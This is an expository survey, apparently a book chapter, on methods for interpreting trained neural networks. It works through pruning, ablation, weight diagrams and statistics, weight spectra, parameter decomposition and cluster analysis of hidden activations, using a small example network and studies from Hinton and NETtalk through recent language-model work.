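Q appears to be the most important unit in its network. An experimenter who started with the unit of lowest exact relevance would remove H2 before P or Q, even though the network needs H2 and could lose both P and Q together without any change.

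Testing pairs would expose both cases, but it takes much more computation. The 300 hidden units of Bullinaria's reading network make 44,850 pairs, which would take about 134 million presentations, compared with 900,000 for single units. Testing every possible group is infeasible, since 300 units form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ groups. A compromise that takes less computation is to remove units cumulatively in several random orders and average the results. With the copied H1, removing either copy first worsens performance by 0.025, and then removing the other worsens it by 3.94. Averaging over the two orders gives each copy 1.98, half the effect of removing both.

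### Merging units instead of deleting them

Sietsma and Dow found redundancy by comparing the units' activations, without measuring error. The designer runs the training set through the network just once and records every hidden unit's activation for each pattern. The designer can remove a unit whose activation never changes after adjusting the biases of the units it feeds, and can merge two units in the same layer if they always respond identically or always oppositely.

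For identical units, the designer adds the outgoing weights. The two copies of H1 become one H1 with a weight of 20, and the output is unchanged for all sixteen patterns. P and Q also respond identically, so they become one unit with a weight of 10 − 10 = 0, which the designer can then remove. The method therefore handles both of the cases where removing single units fails.

Removing a unit that is the opposite of another takes one more step. Suppose a second unit always equals 1 − H1 and has a weight of −10 to the output. It contributes −10 × (1 − H1), which equals −10 + 10H1, so the designer can delete it, add 10 to H1's own weight and subtract 10 from the output's bias.

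In trained networks, units are seldom exactly constant or exactly alike, so the designer has to judge how close is close enough to remove one. The comparison also covers only the training patterns, and two units that respond alike to all of those may respond differently to a new one. Sietsma and Dow observed that fewer units could be removed from networks trained with noise. In 1988 they reported that pruning an oversized network gave a small one that performed at least as well as the original. On their demonstration problem, networks that started at the pruned size with random weights could not learn the task reliably.

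A further stage of Sietsma and Dow's method shows how pruning can change the way a network reaches its answers, even when the answers stay right. Suppose a layer has three on-off units and there are four training patterns. Two units have four combinations, enough to tell the patterns apart, so one of the three is unnecessary. But suppose that unit came on when exactly one of the other two was on, and the output unit copied it. Without it, the output unit would have to compute the exclusive-or of the other two, which no single weighted sum can do. Sietsma and Dow allowed for this by adding another hidden layer, so their method tends to turn short, wide networks into long, narrow ones.

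### Ablation and retraining

Ablation measures how much a trained network depends on a unit by switching that unit off and leaving every other weight unchanged. Skeletonization retrains the network after each removal, so the resulting performance depends on what the remaining units can learn to do once a unit is gone.

In the original example network, ablating H1 reduces the number of correct answers by four, and ablating H2 reduces it by one. Suppose the experimenter instead removes H1 and then retrains. H2 used to detect the blank pattern, but nothing prevents its weights from changing to the ones H1 had (10 from A and B, 0 from C and D, and a bias of −15). The network would then get fifteen patterns right, as it does when only H2 is removed. Training might not find those weights, but if it did, the two removals would appear equally harmless, and the result would not show what either unit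 did before.

The same doubt applies to Mozer and Smolensky's most successful experiment, the train problem. Every skeleton used one of two pairs of features, either long car and triangular load or open car and white wheels, and each pair gives a rule that is true of the trains. But the full network used nearly all seven features, so it was not following either rule alone. The two possible skeletons would give different answers for a new train with a long car and a triangular load but a closed car and dark wheels, and we could not tell from either one what the full network would answer.

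Reed and Marks warn that pruning does not always improve generalization, because it may remove redundant elements and leave the network's responses essentially unchanged. That would be ideal for someone who wants to explain the original network. But the more retraining changes the remaining weights, the weaker the case for treating the pruned network as a description of the original.

### Rules that cover most cases

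Mozer and Smolensky reasonably defend a simple network that is right in 95 per cent of cases. Most people would rather have the rule "on when A and B are both on" than a list of weights, and it is clear which case the rule leaves out.

The percentage depends on how often each case comes up, though. If half the patterns the network received in use were blank, the same rule would be right at most half the time. A high score also doesn't mean the missing cases are unimportant. In the example network, the task needs hidden units only because of the one missing pattern.

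A more serious limit is that agreement with the outputs is not evidence about the mechanism. Anyone could find the A-and-B rule by listing the sixteen answers, without looking inside the network. The version of the example network with H1's signs reversed gives the same answers, even though its H1 is off whenever the rule applies. The 95 per cent defence therefore justifies using a skeleton only as a summary of what a network does. Claiming that the original works the same way requires a further test, such as using the skeleton to predict mistakes that the full network will make on new inputs.

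### Segee and Carter's test of spare weights

If large networks contain many spare copies, they should survive damage better than pruned ones. Segee and Carter tested this in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks* (1991), using networks with one input and one output that learned the sine of a number between −π and π. The networks had one, two or three hidden layers and between 150 and 250 weights. Segee and Carter trained them in pairs with the same starting weights. They trained one network in each pair normally and removed the other's least relevant unit, by Mozer and Smolensky's estimate, after every 500 passes through the 50 training values. After 30,000 passes, they set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much the error rose.

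In the pair that Segee and Carter describe in detail, the full network had 180 weights and the pruned one had 62, but the full network was no more tolerant of damage. Losing any one of several weights in the full network raised the error by at least 0.707, which is the error of a network that always answers 0 on this task. Hardly any weight smaller than about 0.3 survived pruning, and the remaining weights matched those in the full network almost one to one. They suggested that the starting weights had already determined which units would matter.

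If the removed units had been spare copies of the important ones, the full network should have withstood the loss of a single weight much better than it did. This is good evidence that the removed units were doing very little. Inferring that a unit does nothing because it can be removed therefore seems to have been sound here, but it took a separate test to find out.

Segee and Carter also found that the size of a unit's weights predicted its importance as well as the relevance estimate did, without the extra backward pass. They conceded that a unit with low relevance could have large weights, but wrote that this did not seem to occur in practice. It did occur with input B in Mozer and Smolensky's cue salience problem. Segee and Carter may not have seen this because a network learning a sine curve has only one input, whereas Mozer and Smolensky's network had several correlated inputs. Judging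 importance by weight size is plausible for networks like Segee and Carter's but risky where inputs or units duplicate one another.

### Selective units and ablation in image classifiers

Larger networks revived the question in 2018. Researchers had found many units in image classifiers that responded mainly to one class of picture, and it seemed natural to assume that these were the important ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, checked by ablation. They scored a unit's selectivity as

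$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean over all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for the rest scores 0.8.

Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095 in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and −0.428 in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the more selective units therefore tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues ablated units by setting them to zero, because they found that setting them to their average activation did more harm. In networks like the example network, though, using the average avoids some of the problems with zero.

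When units were removed cumulatively in random order, networks that had memorized randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, the five that generalized best were more robust to this removal than the five that generalized worst.

Morcos and colleagues discuss dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction of the units at each step. They reasoned that a memorizing network could withstand dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others, though only to as many as the dropout fraction required. Consistent with this, networks trained with dropout of 10 to 30 per cent lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout fraction used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels were much more sensitive to further removals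 than those trained on true labels. As with the copied H1, a test that removed one unit at a time would miss this redundancy, which here occurs on a larger scale.

Other researchers soon questioned what the weak correlation meant. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that some units matter a good deal for particular classes even though they barely affect overall accuracy, and that individual units were more specialized towards single classes than random combinations of units were. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) explains that ablating a selective unit can lower accuracy for some classes and raise it for others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. It also notes that cumulative ablation, unlike single-unit ablation, had suggested that selectivity helps, and that redundancy between units might explain the disagreement.

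Ablation, even of whole groups of units, can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it had to develop them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalizing selectivity during training. Their networks did not need selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating class-selective units does more damage early in training than later.

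### Compensation in language models

In language models, ablation often does less harm than expected because other parts of the model seem to make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer (a layer that carries information from one word's position to another's), another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that trains a network to manage with parts missing.

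A network can appear to repair damage even when no unit switches on to compensate. Suppose that whenever H1 is on, it adds about 10 to the output's input and also turns on another unit, which subtracts 2. Ablating H1 removes both effects, so the output's input falls by about 8 instead of 10. The network seems to have repaired a fifth of the damage, but the drop is smaller only because the other unit turned off along with H1.

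Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the compensation in language models works this way. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed only in the detail that made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two units carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. They varied that signal in steps, on a scale where a dose of 1 is the unit's normal activation for a statement, −1 is its activation for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between them.

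On this scale, setting a unit to zero can reverse its evidence for one statement and strengthen it for another, instead of removing it. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. The halfway point is 2, so a dose of 1 corresponds to a distance of 1 from that point. For the true statement, an activation of 0 is then a dose of −2, beyond the −1 that the false statement's activation would give. For the false statement, it is a dose of +2, twice the normal signal.

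Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict, and modelled the contribution as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where λ is the dose and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on it. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the unit contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is gone and 3 when it is reversed. It would look like a backup that had come to the rescue, although neither number in its formula had changed. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal in this way. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between fairly well.

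Rushing and Nanda had earlier concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. The new result doesn't settle the question for language models in general. It comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units because their outgoing weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity. They also acknowledge that their test doesn't rule out other smooth curves. But the result does show that compensation after an ablation is not, on its own, evidence of a dormant backup component.

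### Training networks to be sparse

Mozer and Smolensky simplified a network after training it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead simplified small language models while training them on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections to trace.

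They then looked for the circuit, or part of the model, that performed each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Their pruning method learned which units to keep and fixed the rest at their average activation. It didn't change the model's weights, apart from a final rescaling of the outputs, so it is much closer to ablation than to retraining a pruned network. It chose the units together, so it could account for their joint effects, and it found much smaller circuits than a method that ranked units by a gradient-based estimate of their importance.

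Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall performance. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections and 12 nodes, the paper's term for units and the points where they read or write. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues found that the circuits could do their tasks with everything else held at its average, and that the full models did badly when only the circuits were ablated.

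Gao and colleagues' study of nested brackets comes closest to the test that a pruned network needs to pass. To decide how many brackets to close, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The pruned network therefore explained something about the original that task scores alone could not have revealed.

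Two successive layers were also redundant, writing nearly the same signal for bracket depth. Deleting the later layer's signal raised the model's loss (its error in predicting the next piece of text) by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a scaled version of the earlier signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. Much as Sietsma and Dow merged units that responded alike, Gao and colleagues therefore removed the later signal from their description and rescaled the earlier one. They caution that rescaling can hide cases in which the units do different jobs.

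Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they thought it unlikely that sparse models would ever match the most capable ones. Even the simple circuits were not completely isolated. The main components for closing strings had 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit used nine, and those for counting brackets had 283.

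Later work has examined individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. The dense models included Pythia-70m, a small language model.

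## Weights: what their patterns and distributions show

Researchers can rarely explain the weights of an ordinary trained network one at a time, so they look for patterns across many of them. Some display a single unit's weights as an image to see what the unit responds to. Others compute statistics on all the weights in a network. Neither approach requires running the network or having its training examples. But a weight only multiplies an activation, and the weights alone don't show which activations will occur.

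### One unit's weights as a picture

A Hinton diagram shows each weight as a small square, white for excitatory and black for inhibitory, with an area proportional to the weight's size. All the weights into one unit form a block, with related inputs next to each other. In the example network, H1's block has equal white squares at A and B and nothing at C and D, while H2's has four equal black squares. A reader who also knows the biases can work out that H1 needs both A and B, and that any single input turns H2 off.

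Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, used these diagrams to read a network that had learned two family trees. One family is English and the other Italian, and each has twelve people. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, produce 104 facts. The network receives a person and a relationship, and must turn on the output unit for each correct answer. For example, given Colin and "has aunt", it should turn on the units for both of Colin's aunts.

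The network has 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships, with one unit on in each group. Each group feeds its own six hidden units. These twelve hidden units feed a central layer of twelve, which feeds a layer of six. That layer feeds 24 output units, one per person. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps, by which point every correct output was above 0.8 and every other output was below 0.2.

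Each person was given a separate input unit to make the task hard. Any two people are equally similar as inputs, and nothing in the input indicates that Colin is young or English. If a hidden unit responds to age or nationality, the network must have learned this from the facts it was trained on.

This input code also makes the diagrams easy to read. Only one person is on at a time, so a hidden unit in the people group receives only that person's weight plus its own bias. If Colin's weight were 3 and the bias 0, the unit's output would be 0.95 whenever the question was about Colin. The unit's 24 weights therefore show how it responds to each of the 24 people, and Hinton could reasonably call them its receptive field. In most networks, several inputs are on at once, so a unit's weights do not list its responses in this way.

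Hinton put the English people in one row of each block and their Italian counterparts directly below. One unit mainly distinguished the two nationalities, while most of the others had similar weights for each pair of counterparts, so nationality had little effect on them. Another unit encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to, although the inputs included none of these features.

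None of the six units encoded the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He thought this was probably because each of the twelve relationships fixes the sex of the answer. An aunt is always a woman, for example, so the network doesn't need the sex of the person in the question. One of the six hidden units for relationships only predicted the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a relationship like "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to encode the sex of the person in the question.

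Hinton proposed listing the people for whom a unit is active, to avoid arguing about whether the network really understands what "old" means. Each unit divides the people into groups, and a division is good if it helps to state the regularities of the domain. For instance, if one unit is on for old people, the central layer can combine it with "has husband" to infer that the answer is also old. Hinton called such a step a micro-inference.

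The diagrams show the groups but not whether later layers use them in this way. Hinton printed no diagram of the central layer, where the features of the person and the relationship have to be combined. The evidence that the network uses the features comes from its answers on four facts he held back from training. He trained the network twice from different starting weights, and it got all four right in one run and three in the other. Direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have favored wrong answers, because in training the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the right one. The network also had a slight tendency to activate the right person's counterpart in the other family, as one would expect if most of its hidden units ignore nationality. These results are good evidence that the network uses shared features, but eight test answers are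 a small sample and don't show what each unit contributes.

### What weight decay does to the sizes

Hinton used weight decay to make the diagrams easier to interpret. After every update he shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent, so a weight could stay large only if the error kept pushing it up. For most of the training his learning rate was 0.01, and each update also carried over 0.9 of the previous one. Under a steady push, the carried-over part makes each update ten times as large, or 0.1 times the slope of the error. A weight $w$ therefore stops changing when

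$$0.1 \times |\text{slope}| = 0.002 \times |w|$$

so the slope is 0.02 times the weight. A weight of 5 has a slope of 0.1 and a weight of 1 has a slope of 0.02. This is why Hinton could say that the final size of a weight indicated how useful it was in reducing the error.

But the slope only measures the effect of a small change. Multiplying a weight by its slope gives a linear estimate of how much the error would rise if the weight were removed, which is $0.02w^2$. For a hidden unit, the estimate is 0.02 times the sum of its squared outgoing weights. So once a network has settled under weight decay, ranking its units by their squared outgoing weights is the same as ranking them by Mozer and Smolensky's derivative, computed on the training error. With the squared error, that estimate put the rule and the exception in the wrong order.

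Weight decay can also split one unit's function between two units. The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so one weight of 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while two weights of 2 add only 8. Hinton noticed that two units sometimes developed very similar sets of weights, each about half the size that a single unit would have needed. Anyone who judged importance by the size of the weights would underrate both units.

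### All the weights as a population

When a network has thousands of weights, a diagram of every unit is too much to take in, so it is attractive to summarize the weights with statistics such as their mean and standard deviation. The example network has ten weights, not counting biases. Four are 10, four are −10 and two are 0, so their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 8.9. If training had started from random values between −0.3 and 0.3, as Hinton's did, the initial standard deviation would have been about 0.17. The increase would show that training made the weights much larger, but not what the network learned.

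| Network | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Mean size, ignoring sign | On for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8.9 | 8 | A and B, or nothing on |
| H1's signs reversed | −6 | 6.6 | 8 | A and B, or nothing on |
| H1 connected to C and D instead of A and B | 0 | 8.9 | 8 | C and D, or nothing on |

Reversing H1 changes the mean and spread of the weights but none of the network's answers. Moving H1's two large weights to other inputs gives the network a different rule, even though all the weight statistics stay the same. The same ten numbers can be assigned to the ten connections in 3,150 ways, all with the same histogram.

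The best-known attempt to learn from large networks in this period is *What connectionist models learn* (Hanson and Burr, 1990). Hanson and Burr argued that connectionist models were unique because researchers could use them to study systematically how learning and representation affect each other, rather than because of distributed representations, the absence of explicit rules or the comparison with the brain. They tried to demonstrate this by analysing several large networks.

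Two of their extended examples were NETtalk and PARSNIP. NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg presented in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce* (1987), reads English text through a seven-character window and pronounces the middle character. Its original version had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. PARSNIP learned to recognize strings of grammatical categories taken from ordinary English sentences. It had 270 input units, 45 hidden units and 270 output units, or 24,300 connections if each layer is fully connected to the next. Both networks generalized rather well to new material.

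The journal printed the article with commentaries, including *Problems of extension, representation, and computational irreducibility* by the Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes. He was sympathetic to much of the article but thought that its statistical details did not offer "a real understanding of how the nets are working". He also found its concept of representation vague and wanted a precise statement of which structure in the network corresponds to which structure in the task. His example was a regular grammar, which a finite automaton (a simple machine with a fixed number of states) represents by generating exactly the same language. He added that a satisfactory notion of representation would also have to include meaning.

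Part of an answer might look like Hinton's family trees network, where the generation unit's activations follow the order of the generations, so a relation among activations corresponds to a relation among people. The mean and standard deviation of the weights don't correspond to anything in the task in this way.

Several other titles in the same issue of the journal are objections, including Van Gelder's "Connectionist models learn what?" and Rager's "The analysis of the learning needs to be deeper". Golden (1990) asked "Are connectionist models just statistical pattern classifiers?" Hanson replied without Burr in "Learning and representation" (1990), which cites works including Gold's 1967 paper on identifying a language from examples and Judd's 1988 paper on how hard it is to train shallow networks.

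*Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* applied another statistical method, factor analysis, to NETtalk after more direct methods had proved inadequate. Factor analysis is meant to account for the variation in many variables with a much smaller number of underlying factors, each a weighted sum of the variables. This shortens the description, but a person still has to interpret each factor.

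### Accidents of training

Suppes also asked which properties of a trained network would reappear if training began from a different starting point. He suspected that many were accidental, and that studying them in detail would be like looking for meaning in the exact sequence of heads and tails from a fair coin. He wanted a theory of how training produces networks, and thought the particular networks mattered less.

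Some of the accidents are easy to identify. Hidden units in the same layer have no natural order. If H1 and H2 swap places and take all their connections with them, the network does exactly the same thing. The signs are just as arbitrary in networks whose activations run from −1 to 1, where the activation function satisfies $f(-x) = -f(x)$. Reversing every weight into a unit, its bias, and every weight out of it gives

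$$(-v)\,f(-x) = v\,f(x)$$

so the next layer receives what it did before. The logistic function allows the same reversal if the next unit's bias changes too, as it did when H1's signs were reversed in the example network.

A layer of $n$ hidden units therefore has $n! \times 2^n$ equivalent versions, which is 8 for the example network and about 4 × 10⁶⁹ for PARSNIP's 45 hidden units. Comparing two trained networks weight by weight makes little sense before matching their units and signs. Population statistics don't depend on the order of the units, so they are easier to compare. Reversing the signs also leaves the mean absolute weight unchanged, as the table shows.

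Suppes's most pessimistic suggestion was that very large networks might be computationally irreducible. No smaller description could then explain in accurate detail how such a network works, and the only way to find out what it does would be to run it, as with the weather. He worried that we might get lost in the details if NETtalk or PARSNIP grew by two, five or ten orders of magnitude. The language models in Ahmad and colleagues' ablation study have over five orders of magnitude more parameters than PARSNIP had connections, yet one or two units carried more than half of the signal for a true-or-false verdict. Researchers have explained parts of such models' behaviour, though a complete account may still be out of reach.

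### Equal weights with unequal effects

Even after allowing for order and sign, the size of a weight is an unreliable guide to what it does. Eight of the example network's ten weights have the same size, but setting them to zero one at a time has different effects:

| Weight set to zero | Value | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| From A or B to H1 | 10 | 4 |
| From C or D to H1 | 0 | 0 |
| From any one input to H2 | −10 | 1 |
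| From H1 to the output | 10 | 4 |
| From H2 to the output | 10 | 1 |

H1 and H2 have equal weights to the output, but removing H1 does four times as much damage as removing H2. This ratio depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If C and D were always off, only four input patterns would be possible, and H1 and H2 would each be on for one of them. Removing either unit would then do the same damage, even with the weights unchanged.

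H2's incoming weights matter so little because H2 is usually saturated. With all four inputs on, its total input is 5 − 40 = −35. Removing one of the weights raises this to −25, which still leaves H2 off. Removing the weight from A to H2 changes the answer only when A is the only input on. Large weights can also cancel each other out, as those of the extra units P and Q did, even though each unit would look as important as H1 in a diagram.

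Weights also reflect correlations in the training data, which is how an unneeded input gained a large weight in Mozer and Smolensky's cue salience problem. In a more extreme case, A and B are always equal in training, so H1 works as long as its two weights add up to 20. Weights of 10 and 10 work as well as 20 and 0, but decay favours the equal split because its sum of squared weights is 200 instead of 400. No training example has one input on without the other, so two equal white squares in a Hinton diagram would not show that the network had learned from the data to require both inputs, though they could easily be read that way. If A later came on alone, H1 would receive −5 with the equal split and stay off, but would receive 5 with weights of 20 and 0 and come on.

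### Changing the data and retraining

Changing something about the training and checking whether a pattern in the weights changes too can show where the pattern comes from. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) did this in *Weight Banding* with a pattern that covers whole layers of convolutional image classifiers, in which each unit applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The pattern was so uniform that they first took it for a bug. In the last convolutional layer, the weights formed horizontal stripes, varying vertically but hardly at all from left to right.

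Petrov and colleagues had to compress the weights to make the stripes visible, because each unit in the layer has a separate grid of weights for every channel of the layer below, too many to display. They reduced the grids to three using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates many grids by mixtures of a few, and displayed the three as red, green and blue.

They suspected that the stripes were caused by global average pooling, which averages each unit's activations over all positions in the image before the final decision. This discards information about where things are, and the stripes might preserve some of it. They built a simplified network that reliably developed stripes, then changed one thing at a time and retrained it.

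Training on images rotated by 90 degrees produced vertical stripes in the weights, so the stripes' direction comes from the images, not from a bug in the code. Removing the pooling step eliminated the stripes, but the final layer then needed a separate weight for each of the 7 × 7 positions, or 49 times as many parameters, and the network overfitted its training images. When pooling ran only from left to right, which preserved vertical position, the stripes unexpectedly disappeared from the last convolutional layer but were clearly visible in the layer before it.

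Petrov and colleagues repeated the rotation and the removal of pooling on three well-known architectures. The results agreed, except that VGG19 kept its stripes without pooling. Pooling is therefore a major cause of the stripes but probably not the only one.

This is close to the kind of explanation Suppes asked for, because it connects a regularity in the weights to the process that produced them. But it doesn't explain how the network recognizes anything. To show that the classifier uses vertical position, one would have to disturb the stripes in a trained network and see which answers change.

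### The spectrum of a weight matrix

The weights between two layers form a matrix, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. Its spectrum is its list of singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns. The largest singular value is the greatest amplification of any pattern. The next is the greatest amplification of any pattern at right angles to the first, and so on. For the example network's first layer,

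$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 & 0 & 0 \\ -10 & -10 & -10 & -10 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the singular values are 22.9 and 8.7.

Comparing a layer's weights with random ones can show that training has changed the layer. In Hinton's network, the weights from the 24 inputs representing people to six hidden units started as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3. Random matrix theory predicts that the singular values of such a matrix will lie roughly between 0.4 and 1.3. If the trained matrix had a singular value of 8, training must have put a strong pattern in the weights.

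From 2018 onwards, Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a way to judge how well a network has been trained from the spectra of its weight matrices, without training or test data. They fitted a power law to the largest squared singular values, in which the density of values of size $\lambda$ falls as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. When $\lambda$ doubles, the density falls to a quarter if $\alpha$ is 2 and to a sixteenth if $\alpha$ is 4. They treated a slower fall, meaning a smaller $\alpha$, as a sign of better training, within limits.

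The spectrum doesn't depend on the order or signs of the hidden units, which are accidents of training. But it also doesn't depend on which inputs the weights come from. If H1 were connected to C and D instead of A and B, the singular values would still be 22.9 and 8.7, although the network would follow a different rule. So we can't work out what a layer computes from its spectrum, though the spectrum may indicate something about the layer's condition.

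### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition, which researchers have pursued since 2025, is meant to explain the computation itself. Researchers try to write a network's weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. In the example network, one part could contain all the weights and the bias belonging to H1, and the other those belonging to H2. The output's bias belongs to neither part and is never removed.

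The H1 part corresponds to the rule and the H2 part to the exception. When A and B are both on, the H1 part alone gives the correct output of 0.993. When no input is on, the H2 part alone gives 0.993. The other eleven patterns require neither part, because the output's bias of −5 alone keeps the output at 0.007.

Parts that add up to the original weights are not necessarily meaningful. Singular value decomposition also splits the first layer into two parts that add up exactly, but each part contains weights into both hidden units. When only A and B are on, using just the larger part gives H1 an input of −0.5 instead of 5, and the output falls to 0.22, which is wrong. Using just the smaller part gives a correct output of 0.993, but only because H2, the unit for the exception, comes on while H1 stays off.

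A test of the decomposition therefore has to compare the hidden activations as well as the outputs. It also has to run the network on inputs, because the weights alone don't show which parts are necessary for each input.

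## Similarity: clustering the patterns of hidden activity

In a network with one hidden layer and no direct connections from input to output, the output units receive only the hidden activations. One might therefore expect the network to treat two inputs alike if they produce nearly the same hidden activations. In the late 1980s, researchers used this idea to study networks whose weights they could not interpret. They recorded the hidden activations for every input, measured the distances between these patterns, and grouped the inputs accordingly. The groups often made good sense, but it was harder to establish whether the network relied on them, because a network never computes the distance between two patterns.

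### From hidden patterns to a tree

The usual method was hierarchical cluster analysis. The experimenter freezes the weights, presents each input in turn and writes down the activation of every hidden unit. Each input then becomes a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. The usual distance between two inputs $p$ and $q$ is the Euclidean one:

$$d(p,q)=\sqrt{\sum_i \left(h_i^p-h_i^q\right)^2}$$

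where $h_i^p$ is the activation of hidden unit $i$ for input $p$.

Each input starts as its own group. The procedure repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. These merges form a tree with the inputs as its leaves. The height of each fork is the distance between the two groups merged there, so cutting the tree at a given height shows the groups at that level.

Once a group has several members, there are several ways to measure its distance from another group. Single linkage uses the nearest pair of members, complete linkage the farthest pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. Suppose three inputs lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line. The first two merge at a distance of 1. The third then joins them at 2 under single linkage, 2.5 under average linkage and 3 under complete linkage. With larger sets of points, the choice of linkage can also change which groups form.

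### Three clusters in the example network

The example network has two hidden units, so we can plot its sixteen hidden patterns in two dimensions. The four patterns with A and B both on lie at (0.993, 0), and the blank pattern lies at (0, 0.993). The other eleven, for which the output is off, lie within 0.01 of one another near (0, 0). The method finds these three tight clusters under any linkage rule.

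The clusters don't follow the network's outputs, though. The rule cluster and the blank pattern both turn the output on, yet they are 1.40 apart, while each is about 0.99 from the cluster that turns it off. Under average linkage, the rule cluster joins the "off" cluster at 0.988 and the blank pattern joins last, at 1.10. Cutting the tree into two groups would therefore leave the blank pattern on its own and everything else together. The tree groups inputs by how the network processes them, and the network uses different units for the rule and the exception.

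The order of those last two merges means very little. The blank pattern would have joined the "off" cluster at 0.991, so the order depends on a difference of 0.002.

However, some changes that alter relevance leave the tree the same. Reversing H1's signs nearly triples its relevance but doesn't change the tree, because all the differences between patterns keep their size. Swapping the two hidden units doesn't change the tree either. Clustering can therefore compare networks that started from different random weights, without first matching their units.

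### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg made that comparison in 1987 with NETtalk, their network for reading English text aloud. The version they analysed had been trained on the 1,000 most common words in a dictionary and got 95 per cent of the speech sounds right. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any one input. A few were easy to describe, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities.

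They suspected that the network organized its hidden activity around pairs of a letter and a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". For each of the 79 pairs in the training words, they averaged the activation of every hidden unit over all the times the pair occurred. They clustered the 79 averages into a tree, using Euclidean distance and complete linkage. The tree separated vowels completely from consonants. Within the vowels, the next division was by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound.

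Two more networks, trained from other random starting weights, ended up with entirely different weights but gave the same hierarchy, apart from some details. This partly answers Suppes's question about which properties of a trained network would reappear if training began again. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not find units with the same function in different networks, and they concluded that one should look for stable properties in groups of cells rather than in single cells or connections.

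A stable tree may still reflect English spelling more than the network. In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg analysed a version of NETtalk with one output unit for each speech sound. He averaged hidden activity over all occurrences of each of 48 sounds and measured similarity by correlation. Vowels and consonants separated again, but the finer divisions differed. The vowels grouped by tongue position, first by how far forward the tongue is and then by how high. The consonants grouped by letter, so sounds commonly spelled with a "t" clustered together.

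The vowel result was surprising because nothing in this version's inputs or outputs described the tongue. Rosenberg looked for an explanation in the dictionary and found that vowels made with similar tongue positions tend to share spellings. For example, the vowels in "boot" and "book" are both spelled with "o" about half the time and with "u" the other half.

He then tested how well he could predict tongue position for ten vowels, using factors from either the hidden activity or a table of spellings alone. For how far forward the tongue was, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.96 from hidden activity and 0.95 from spellings. For tongue height, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.79. Most of the phonetic information the network seemed to have learned was therefore already in the spellings, although the network may have used neighbouring letters to represent height more accurately.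 Fitting three or four factors to only ten vowels also makes high correlations easier to obtain.

Similarity in the inputs can explain much in other tasks too. Gorman and Sejnowski's 1988 network learned to distinguish sonar echoes off a metal cylinder from those off a rock, using a set of 208 echoes. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no hidden units and labels each new echo the same as the most similar known one, was right 82.7 per cent of the time on the same data. If the hidden patterns of such a network formed two neat clusters, one would need to cluster the raw echoes as well before crediting the network with the division.

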